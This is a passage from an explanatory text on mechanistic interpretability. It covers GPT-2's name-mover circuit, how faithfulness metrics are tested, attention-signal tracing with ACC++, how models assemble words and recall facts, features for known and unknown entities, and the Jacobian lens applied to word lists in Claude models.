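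The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers have already copied it, and more when they haven't. McDougall and colleagues could not determine exactly what the backup heads respond to. Removing the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts "Mary" had little effect on most backup heads.

It is also unclear why models learn to compensate. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout, so at least this form of self-repair doesn't require dropout.

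### Three tests for a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a full explanation. The first is faithfulness, meaning the circuit alone should do the task about as well as the whole model. To test this, they kept the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads at the positions where those heads matter and replaced all other head outputs with averages over comparison sentences. The logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56.

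A faithful circuit can still leave out part of the mechanism. If a model has two identical circuits that can each produce the answer, a researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness but miss the other. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the model's original preference for "Mary", which shows that the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism.

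The third criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to affect the circuit's performance, at least once certain other heads have been removed. All 26 heads passed, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The 26-head circuit was also not the only faithful one. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backups or the negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads showed that the smaller circuit was less complete, but both circuits did about equally badly in a search for the most damaging sets to remove. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, 2025) reports a similar result for Llama 3 models, in which several small sets of heads are each sufficient for a task. What a head does in these models also depends on which other heads are active.

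Researchers can also test a circuit by checking what it predicts about new sentences. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives Mary the milk. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence was about John. This is good evidence that duplicate detection plays a role, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

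### How faithfulness depends on the ablation

The 87% figure depends on the test as well as the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with small changes to the method. Scores fell when they replaced the outputs of excluded heads with outputs from a single comparison sentence instead of an average, and rose when they cut individual connections between components instead of whole heads. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections, so cutting connections is arguably the better test of their hypothesis. The median score on that test was well over 100%, which means the circuit's output favored "Mary" more strongly than the full model's did.

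The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second.

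An average can also hide large errors on individual sentences. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for the worst cases within the original task and found sentences, some involving romantic contexts, on which the circuit's output was far from the model's.

Miller and colleagues conclude that one can't define the best circuit for a set of sentences without specifying the ablation. Replacing a head's output with an average removes the information that varies between the comparison sentences, such as which name to predict, but keeps what they share, such as that a name should come next. Setting the output to zero removes both. The 26 heads therefore explain how the model chooses between two names, but not how it determines that a name should come next.

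### The signals between heads

Path patching can show that one head affects another, but not what information passes between them. Its results also depend on the choice of comparison sentences. Franco and Crovella developed a method that needs only one run on the original sentence.

It starts from the matrix that a head's QK circuit uses to compare two positions. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into pairs of directions. With x for the vector at the attending position and y for the vector at the position it attends to, the score before scaling becomes

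score = Σₖ σₖ (x · uₖ)(vₖ · y)

Each term multiplies how far x points along uₖ by how far y points along vₖ, and σₖ sets the strength of that pair. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found that a high score on the name task usually came from 20 or fewer pairs, often just two or three. The other terms roughly cancelled out. The directions uₖ and vₖ come from the model's parameters, so, unlike the feature pairs that Kamath and colleagues used for "Aunt Sally", they can be found without training an autoencoder.

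*Talking Heads* (2024) had already found that layers communicate through narrow subspaces like these. A three-dimensional one in GPT-2 represents the positions of items in a list. When a list is long, the items crowd this subspace and the model has trouble copying the right one.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, turned the idea into a general method, known as ACC. For a head that attends strongly to a token, ACC looks for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace. Softmax makes this hard to calculate, so ACC uses a simpler quantity:

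relative attention = score of the chosen token − average score of the other tokens

This is a sum of contributions from each pair of directions and each earlier component. ACC first picks the smallest set of directions that accounts for the total, then the smallest set of components. In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on this work, Franco and Crovella report that removing the resulting signals affected the model's performance but barely changed the vectors. They also found signals that direct a head's attention to the attention sink.

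### Smaller circuits with ACC++

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, improved the method and called the new version ACC++. It has four steps:

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions between which it attends strongly.
2. Split the vector at one of these positions into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Project each output onto each of the head's directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
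4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight and remove them, strongest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the attention.

To find signals in the keys, the method does the same for all the tokens that compete for the head's attention. It starts with the components that directly affect the answer and traces their signals back through the model. Because ACC++ calculates the actual softmax weight and considers each component and direction together, it can leave out many components that ACC included. The table gives average circuit sizes for the name task, counting a component separately at each position.

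| Model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Most of the signals used a single direction. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from texts where it was strong, and had a judge model test the description against random texts. The descriptions did better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma, the largest of the three models. Doing better than chance is an easy test to pass, as it was for the neuron descriptions tested on random text.

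### One task, several circuits

Because ACC++ traces each sentence separately, Franco and colleagues could compare circuits across sentences. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, the circuits depended more on the wording of the template. Wang and colleagues averaged over both name orders, so their 26-head circuit may combine parts of two circuits. Miller and colleagues had found that this circuit's faithfulness was consistently higher when the repeated name came first.

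The two groups in GPT-2 small share many components, including head 9.9, one of the name movers, but this head receives different information in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, writes the same signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 matches the two. When the correct name comes first, the signals instead concern more general patterns of repetition and parallel structure.

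This changes the interpretation of the "not this one" signal. In the Jack and Kelly sentence, head 8.6 seems to help at least as much by indicating which name to choose as by indicating which to avoid. Attention weights can't easily distinguish the two, because raising the score of "Kelly" and lowering the score of "Jack" both shift attention from Jack to Kelly.

Franco and colleagues also traced the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in the multilingual model mGPT. The circuits used many of the same components in all four languages, but some signals were language-specific. They grouped first by name order and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese overlapping the most.

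ACC++ still depends on a threshold that Franco and colleagues set with a rule of thumb, and it can't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP layers out of their circuit, although GPT-2 small could no longer do the task when they switched off all the MLP layers after the first.

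## Recognizing a name and recalling facts about it

In the sentence about Mary and John, the answer is already in the text, and attention heads only need to find it. But to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", a model has to get the answer from its parameters. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers studying models with fewer than ten billion parameters described this process in three steps. Early layers join the tokens of the name, MLP layers add facts about the person, and attention heads later carry the requested fact to the end of the sentence.

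The first two steps happen mainly at the last token of the name. The mask prevents the position of "Michael" from receiving any information from "Jordan", so the vector there could belong to any Michael. "Jordan" is the first position where the model can combine both words.

### Joining the pieces of a word

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that have their own token in Llama 2 7B into smaller pieces, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They compared the vector at the last piece with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. Around layer 15, the closest embedding was the original word's in more than 80% of cases.

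Words that the tokenizer itself splits have no embedding to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues copied the vector at the last piece of each word into a new prompt where the model had to repeat the word twice. Given only a vector from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word 64% of the time. No layer's vector worked for 22.6% of the words, so the model may not represent them as units.

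Attention combines the pieces of a word. In the first two or three layers, the last piece of a two-token word attends strongly to the first piece, and then this attention falls by up to 90%. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) found heads in the same model that specialize in combining pieces, which they call subword-merging heads. These heads move information from earlier pieces of a word to later pieces of the same word, but do not simply copy from the previous token everywhere. Ferrando and Voita identified them by measuring how much each position contributes to a head's output, because attention weights alone can be misleading. These heads are in the lower layers and are among the most important heads there.

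The MLP layers then add a representation of the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed only the MLP outputs that pointed to the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover from the vectors fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random MLP outputs made almost no difference. When they split the names of countries and asked for the capital, accuracy fell from 88% to 41% if they removed the outputs that pointed to the country, and to 74% if they removed random ones. The model therefore uses the joined word to answer the question.

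Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP's role as looking up words in an "inner lexicon". Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this step in more detail with pairs of split words that share one piece. Llama 2 7B reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but reconstructs "error" badly from "err" and "or". When two words share their last piece, only attention can bring the difference between them to that piece. When they copied the attention output in the model's second layer from the successful word to the failed one, the final vector moved 53% of the way toward the successful word. In pairs that share the first piece, such as "fo-lder" and "fo-od", copying the attention output moved the vector only 1% of the way, while copying the MLP output moved it 53%.

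The signal from attention is small and points only weakly toward the whole word, so most of the assembly happens in the MLP. Busigin and Pinter argue that this is a continuous computation and not a look-up, because the result improved smoothly as they scaled the MLP's output up from zero. That test seems too weak to settle the question. They scaled the output after the neurons had fired, and adding only part of a vector from a look-up table would also have a graded effect.

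All twelve models tested showed this division of labor. Models with rotary encoding needed one to five layers for most of the processing, and models with learned position vectors needed five to ten. Failures can be visible in the output. For example, given "advance" and "d" as separate tokens, Llama 2 7B predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet".

The method compares each word with a single-token version of it, so it excludes most rare names. Other evidence suggests that models treat full names similarly. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that information about the individual tokens disappears from the vectors in multi-token words and in names such as "Neil Young", probably because the model has replaced the pieces with a representation of the whole.

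### Adding facts at the last token of the name

The first strong evidence about where recall happens came from causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It uses three runs:

1. The model completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the researchers record all its vectors.
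2. They add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle".
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one vector from the first run, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Restoring vectors in late layers at the end of the sentence also had a strong effect, as expected so close to the prediction.

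In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined the vector at the last token of the name. They scored every token in the vocabulary against this vector, as the model does at the final layer, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Joe Montana", these included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". They measured the share of the 50 that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. In GPT-2 XL, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with about 4% for the average embedding of the name's tokens.

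Removing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position lowered the share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. The question comes later in the text, so the model adds many facts about Joe Montana before the text indicates which one is needed.

Some explanations reduce this step to a single connection. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one large weight connecting a "Golden Gate Bridge" neuron to an "in San Francisco" neuron. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) draws a similar diagram for the "Jordan" token, but presents it as idealized and notes that superposition complicates it. Such diagrams correctly show a property of the name triggering a fact, but they understate the scale. The experiments had to remove whole groups of layers, and facts seem to be spread over many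 neurons, as Shone and Dunlap found.

The role of the MLP layers also varies between models, so it is not a general rule that MLP layers store facts and attention moves them. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two sites as Meng and colleagues in every language model it tested, but with both attention and MLP layers active at the name. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLP layers matter most in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, but early attention layers matter most in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. This was still true when the name was a single token, so the attention layers in Qwen must do more than join the pieces of a name.

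### Carrying the requested fact to the end

To find out when the information moves, Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to chosen words. They set those attention scores to minus infinity, as the mask does for later tokens, across windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in the six-billion-parameter GPT-J.

Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, such as "plays the sport of", lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. So the last position receives information about the question before it receives information about the person. This order held even in sentences that mention the person later.

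Geva and colleagues then checked whether the attention layers had already selected the answer. For 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2 XL, the word that at least one attention layer promoted most at the last position was the model's final answer. For MLP layers, the figure was only 31.3%. When the last position could not attend to the name, the figure for attention layers fell to 30.2%.

The attention heads do more than copy the most prominent fact. When attention selected the answer, that answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the vector at the name. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the parameters of some head linked the name to the answer, so some of the knowledge seems to be in the heads. These figures depend on translating intermediate vectors into words, which is approximate, especially in early layers. The blocking experiments don't require this translation, but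 information can still bypass a block through other positions.

### Several weak contributions add up

If heads at the last position used the question to pick out one fact, they should ignore basketball when the sentence is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". But Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found a head in Pythia 2.8B that still promotes "basketball" there. They identified four kinds of contribution to the answer:

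- Subject heads attend to the name and promote facts about it, whether or not the question asks for them.
- Relation heads attend to words such as "plays the sport of" and promote many sports, whoever the person is.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do some of each.
- MLP layers at the last position promote many answers of the right type, without favoring the correct one.

The correct answer scores highest because only it gets support from both the name and the question. The table shows this with invented numbers for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

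| Contribution to the score | basketball | Chicago | tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the name | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| From the question | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If these were the only candidates, the name alone would give "basketball" a probability of 0.47, the same as "Chicago". Both contributions together give it 0.79. If the model doubled every contribution, the probability would rise to 0.96, because softmax amplifies differences between scores. The wrong answers that each head promotes therefore have little effect on the model's prediction.

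Chughtai and colleagues classified a head as a subject head only if its contribution from the name was more than ten times its contribution from the question, and as a relation head only if the reverse was true. When they replaced the outputs of the strongest relation heads with outputs from sentences about other subjects, performance did not fall on average, which supports the claim that these heads don't depend on the person. But the dataset was small and handwritten, and early results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

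This account revises the third step of Geva and colleagues. Part of the selection happens when the model adds up the heads' outputs, so the heads don't have to select the right fact from the name themselves. The account may also help explain the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Training on the first sentence strengthens a route from A's last token to a prediction of B, and that route doesn't lead from B to A.

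### Why a successful edit does not show where a fact is stored

Meng and colleagues took their tracing results as a sign that middle MLP layers store facts, and tested this by changing one. Their method, ROME, edits the second matrix W of a single MLP layer, which turns neuron activations into the layer's output. Let k be the activations at the last token of "Space Needle", and let v be an output that makes the model answer "Paris". ROME changes the matrix to

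W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v, so the layer now produces the new output for the Space Needle. The matrix C, computed from activations on Wikipedia text, limits the damage to other facts. If C were the identity matrix instead and k had length 1, a name whose activations have a dot product of 0.6 with k would receive 60% of the change.

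In a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after editing with ROME, nearly the same as the 99.6% after ordinary training of a single layer. On a harder set of false statements, only ROME, of the methods tested, made edits that carried over to rephrased sentences and mostly left similar subjects alone. Meng and colleagues saw this as confirmation that these layers have an important role in storing facts.

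Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact. If an edit works because it reaches the place where a fact is stored, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knows and edited each in several layers. Tracing located many of these facts outside the layers that researchers usually edit, but ROME could still change them. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 in layer 6, the usual choice, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

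ROME reached at least 96% of the maximum possible change in every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

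Editing a layer can change a model's answer even if that layer never contained the original fact, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose the fact is in layers 12 to 16, which together add 3 to the score of "Seattle", and an edit makes layer 6 add 8 to the score of "Paris". The model will answer "Paris", even though the later layers still contain the original fact. A successful edit therefore shows where one can override an answer, but tracing is the method that shows which vectors carry the information used to produce it.

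Hase and colleagues do not reject tracing. It correctly pointed to the last token of the name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. But ROME's success is not additional evidence that a particular layer stores the fact.

### Whether the model knows the name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Gemma 2 that distinguish familiar names from names the model knows nothing about. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they left out the names in between.

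For each sparse autoencoder feature, they calculated

separation = share of known names where it is active − share of unknown names where it is active

and the reverse for features of unknown names. They then picked the features whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest. One feature in the two-billion-parameter model fired on "Michael Jordan", "LeBron James" and the film "12 Angry Men". Another fired on "Michael Joordan", the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men". The features that worked for all four types were in the middle layers, after the model had joined the name. On 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, the unknown-name feature fired more often and the known-name feature less often.

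To test whether the model uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version 100 questions about unknown names. The unmodified model declined to answer some of them, for example by saying it had no access to the information. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) calls this knowledge abstention, to distinguish it from refusing a harmful request. Adding the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every time, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature reduced abstention slightly, and the model made up an answer when asked about Wilson Brown.

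The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so these results show what the features can do at an extreme strength. The researchers also changed the model's parameters so that no component could write in the direction of the unknown-name feature. The model then abstained much less often, which is better evidence of what the feature normally does. Results in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

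The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before Google trained the chat version to decline. Chat training therefore seems to have connected an existing classification to a new behavior. The unknown-name feature also affects recall directly by reducing later heads' attention to the name when they extract facts from it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) also found signs of circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track the extent of the model's knowledge (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) summarizes a 2025 account of this kind. In that account, the model declines to answer by default, features for familiar names suppress this default, and the model makes up an answer when they suppress it wrongly.

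That account would explain how a model can recognize a name without being able to recall the fact it was asked for. A model might recall a player's team and sport but not the player's birthplace. The name would still count as known under Ferrando and colleagues' definition, and the known-name feature could keep the model from declining to answer. Relation heads like those Chughtai and colleagues found would promote city names whoever the player was, so the model could produce a plausible city without having recalled the player's birthplace.

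*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* provides some indirect support. It reports that one of the 32,768 features in a small model's autoencoder promotes "As", the word that opens the model's refusals. A similar search for a feature for wrong answers found only features related to topics, phrasing and answer format. If the model had a separate category for making things up, it was not among the autoencoder's features.

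### From Dallas to Austin

Some questions require two recalls in a row. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could first recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could use a learned direct association between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model does both.

The researchers replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million learned features and calculated how strongly the active features affected each other on this sentence. The result is an attribution graph, which they simplified by grouping similar features by hand. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features for saying the name of a capital. Both of these groups then activate features for saying "Austin". The "Dallas" features also activate the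 "Austin" features without going through "Texas", but more weakly.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

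In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the middle step, the "Texas" features, with "California" features taken from the same sentence about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the text still mentioned Dallas. This is hard to explain by a direct association between Dallas and Austin alone. Texas therefore meets the definition of an internal classification, even though the word never appears in the text. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state also worked in some cases, but required stronger interventions.

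The method takes the attention patterns from the original model as given, so it can't explain why any head attends to "Dallas". Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The example shows that Haiku can recall in two steps, but not how often it does.

Two-step recall also depends on timing, because the second recall can use only the layers after the first recall. *Too Late to Recall* examined this problem in LLaVA models, which add image input to an existing language model. To answer a question about a pictured landmark, such a model must recognize the landmark and then recall the fact. The underlying language models use early MLP layers at the name to recall facts, but in the LLaVA versions only the later site, at the end of the text, was active. According to the paper, the model recognizes the landmark in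 an image too late for the early layers to add the information they would have added to a written name.

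## Recognizing what a list of words has in common

In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues studied what Claude models represent as they read a list whose category is unstated, such as a list of animals that begins "shark, camel, owl". They gave the models lists of 80 words and examined the vector at each comma using the Jacobian lens, a technique they had developed to translate vectors from the middle of a model into words.

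### The Jacobian lens

Geva and colleagues read the vector for "Joe Montana" as if it came from the last layer, a method called the logit lens. It assumes that middle layers represent words along the same directions as the last layer, which is a poor approximation in early layers. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead measures how a small change to a middle-layer vector would change the final vectors.

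A matrix called the Jacobian contains these effects. Each entry gives the change in one number of a final vector when one number of the middle vector rises slightly, relative to the size of that rise. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over a thousand texts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onward:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

They then read a vector h from that layer with

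lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and W_U is the matrix that scores tokens at the end of the model. The result is a ranked list of the words that h would, on average, dispose the model to say, now or later in the text.

The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text. Suppose a small push along a direction changes the score of "whale" by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 in three texts, and the score of "the" by 0.9, −0.8 and −0.1. The averages are 0.5 and 0, so the lens associates the direction only with "whale".

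At each layer, each token has a fixed direction called its lens vector. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that a token's score is the dot product of h with its lens vector, divided by a number that is the same for all tokens. The ranking of tokens therefore depends only on the dot products.

The J-lens is worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token through most of the model, but better at revealing intermediate steps. For a question about the color of the fourth planet from the Sun, it shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens, an older method trained to match the model's final prediction, shows "red" in every layer from 38% of the way through the model onward. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the averaged Jacobian to the best linear readout and works out how the two differ when the vectors aren't normally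 distributed or the model isn't linear.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses what the lens shows, following the same logic as the experiment that replaced Texas with California. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When they swapped the vector's components along the "spider" and "ant" lens vectors, the answer changed to "6". Swaps like this produced the expected new answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions.

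The paper gives a layer's depth as a percentage of the model's total depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are mostly noise up to about layer 38, and after about layer 92 they show little except the next token.

### Reading an 80-word list

In the list experiments, a word counted as present at a comma if it was among the top 25 tokens in at least one layer between 38 and 92. After the single word "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean", which are all related to sharks but are not all animals. After eight animals, the readout contained mostly animal names, including some that had not appeared in the list.

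When all 80 words came from one category, nearly all of them were present by the time the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. Each layer has only 25 places, but the count combines about 14 layers, so there is room for the whole list.

When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any comma. This number didn't rise as the list grew, because all but the most recent few words dropped out. At layer 79 alone, only one or two were present.

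These numbers are much lower than the "few dozen concepts at a time" in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers. That figure comes from a different measurement, which counts how many lens vectors help to reconstruct a middle vector better than random directions do, with a median of about 25. This measurement counts "shark", "whale" and "fish" as three even if they are all active because the text is about sea animals.

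The readout also changed quickly when the category did. In a list of eight animals followed by eight colors, color words dominated the readout after the first color. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category appeared at the start of its block, stayed until the end, and disappeared within the first few words of the next block. Words from early in a block remained in the readout as long as the category continued, so they disappeared because the category changed, not because too many tokens had passed.

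A model can represent two categories at one position. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals while it copied an unrelated sentence. When one category was in the readout at a token, the other was also there 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if the two were independent. So lack of room doesn't seem to be why the animals disappear in the lists. The colors may displace them because the animals are no longer relevant.

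### One category or many words

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the model as representing the shared category by using the lens vectors of the category's members together. They conclude that it is not recalling dozens of separate items, because words it has not read cannot be memories of the list.

Next-word prediction may be a simpler explanation for part of the result. At a comma in a list of animals, the next word will probably be another animal, so any model that predicts well must raise the scores of many animal names. Gurnee and colleagues left out the last few layers to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that next-word predictions sometimes appear in the middle layers too. Prediction is a less natural explanation for the unrelated lists, because about six earlier words stayed in the readout even though such lists seldom repeat a word.

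The list experiments also involved no intervention, so they don't show whether the model uses the category to continue the list. A similar experiment with languages suggests that it might not. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named, and exchanged lens vectors such as "Spanish" and "French". The results depended on the task:

- When they asked for the language, the model answered "French" about a Spanish passage.
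- When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez.
- When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.
- When they asked whether the passage changed language partway through, it still noticed an inserted French sentence.

The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks. Hugging Face's *J-Space* infers that the model has at least two routes for the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for explicit report and flexible reasoning. By analogy, a model might continue a list of animals without using the "animal" content shown by the lens, but need that content to answer "What do these words have in common?" Removing the lens vectors for "animal" and comparing the model's performance on the two tasks would test this.

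For animals in particular, the lens vectors may capture only part of what the model uses. In a test with 16 kinds of question, Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals or number words at normal strength. Country swaps gave the expected new answer in 42 of 48 cases. Animal swaps rarely worked, and number swaps never did. The failures were concentrated in cases where the original word was weak in the readout before the swap.

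### The geometry of a category

A single "animal" direction could produce the same readout as many separate animal vectors. Suppose the direction for "animal" is (3, 0, 0), "shark" is (3, 2, 0) and "owl" is (3, 0, 2). Adding the animal direction to a vector raises the scores of "shark", "owl" and any other animal built in the same way by 9 each. The lens would then list many animals, including some the model hadn't read, although the model had added only one direction. Because the lens ranks tokens by dot products, its ranking alone can't show whether the model added one direction or many animal vectors.

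Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proposed a geometry of this kind in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They took the vectors that Gemma and Llama 3 use to score words and rescaled them to make the directions for unrelated concepts perpendicular. In their account, the direction for a broad category is perpendicular to the difference between that category and a narrower one within it, as in the toy vectors, where "shark" minus "animal" is (0, 2, 0). Making a text more about animals therefore doesn't favor one animal over another. Categories at the same level, such as mammals, birds and fish, form the corners of a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions. Park and colleagues tested this on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy.

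Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues replied in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that both patterns arise almost automatically in spaces with many dimensions, even for groups of words with nothing in common. Suppose three unrelated words have the perpendicular vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their average, which represents the "category", is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the first word minus the average is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The dot product of these two vectors is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the category is perpendicular to the difference between it and its member. The three words also form a triangle, although the grouping is arbitrary.

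Park and colleagues' test on held-out words provides better evidence. They estimated a direction from some members of a category, and it also picked out other members. An arbitrary group would fail this test. In the example, a fourth word whose vector is perpendicular to the first three has a dot product of zero with their average.

Even if a model has a direction for birds, its category may differ from a person's. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with data from classic psychology experiments on categories. The models' groupings broadly matched human ones, but distances within a group reflected typicality poorly. By the study's measure, the models also compressed items into categories more efficiently than people did, but lost finer distinctions such as typicality. The main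 comparison used vectors for single words outside any text, so it doesn't show how a model would group the same words in a list.

### Heads that carry the readout

Information about "shark" can reach a later comma only through attention. Gurnee and colleagues looked for attention heads that specialize in moving content the lens can read. They called these broadcast heads, after global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory in which a small shared store makes information available to many specialized processes. According to Anthropic's summary, the results don't show whether Claude is conscious.

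They selected the heads from the model's parameters, without running it on any text:

1. They passed the lens vectors through each head's OV circuit and measured the average length of the output, relative to the output for random directions.
2. They checked whether the output for a token, such as "shark", still resembled that token's own lens vector more than the others. A token scored 1 if its own vector was the closest match, 1/2 if it was the second closest, and so on. They compared the average with the same measure for random directions, so a head that copies everything would score zero.
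3. They ranked the heads on both measures, kept each head's worse rank, and chose the top 1% of heads in layers 38 to 92.

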